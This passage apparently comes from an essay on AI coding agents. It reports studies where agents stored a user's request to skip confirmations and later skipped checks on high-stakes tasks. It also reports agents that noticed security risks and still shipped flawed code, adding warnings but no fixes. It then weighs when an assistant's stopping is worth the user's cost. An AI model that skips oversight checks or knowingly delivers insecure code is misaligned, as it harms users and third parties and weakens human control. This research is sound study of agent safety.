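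An agent's memory can make this worse. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) found that when users told agents to stop asking for confirmation during minor coding chores, the agents made notes of the request, which later led them to skip checks on high-stakes tasks.

An agent that notices a risk may still deliver insecure code. In Deng and colleagues' repeated tasks, the flaw came back in 434 runs across all prompts and models. In 90 of these, the agent had recognized the danger, often adding a warning or a comment instead of a fix. They recommend that an unresolved risk stop the agent from finishing. Ji and colleagues similarly want the software around the model to require confirmation for broad or irreversible actions.

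The user bears *q* every time the assistant stops like this, so an assistant that stopped for every possible flaw would soon become a nuisance. Stopping makes most sense when a wrong guess would hurt people other than the user and the assistant can't easily make the code safe. For the upload function, a folder that might hold colleagues' salaries would be a good reason to stop.
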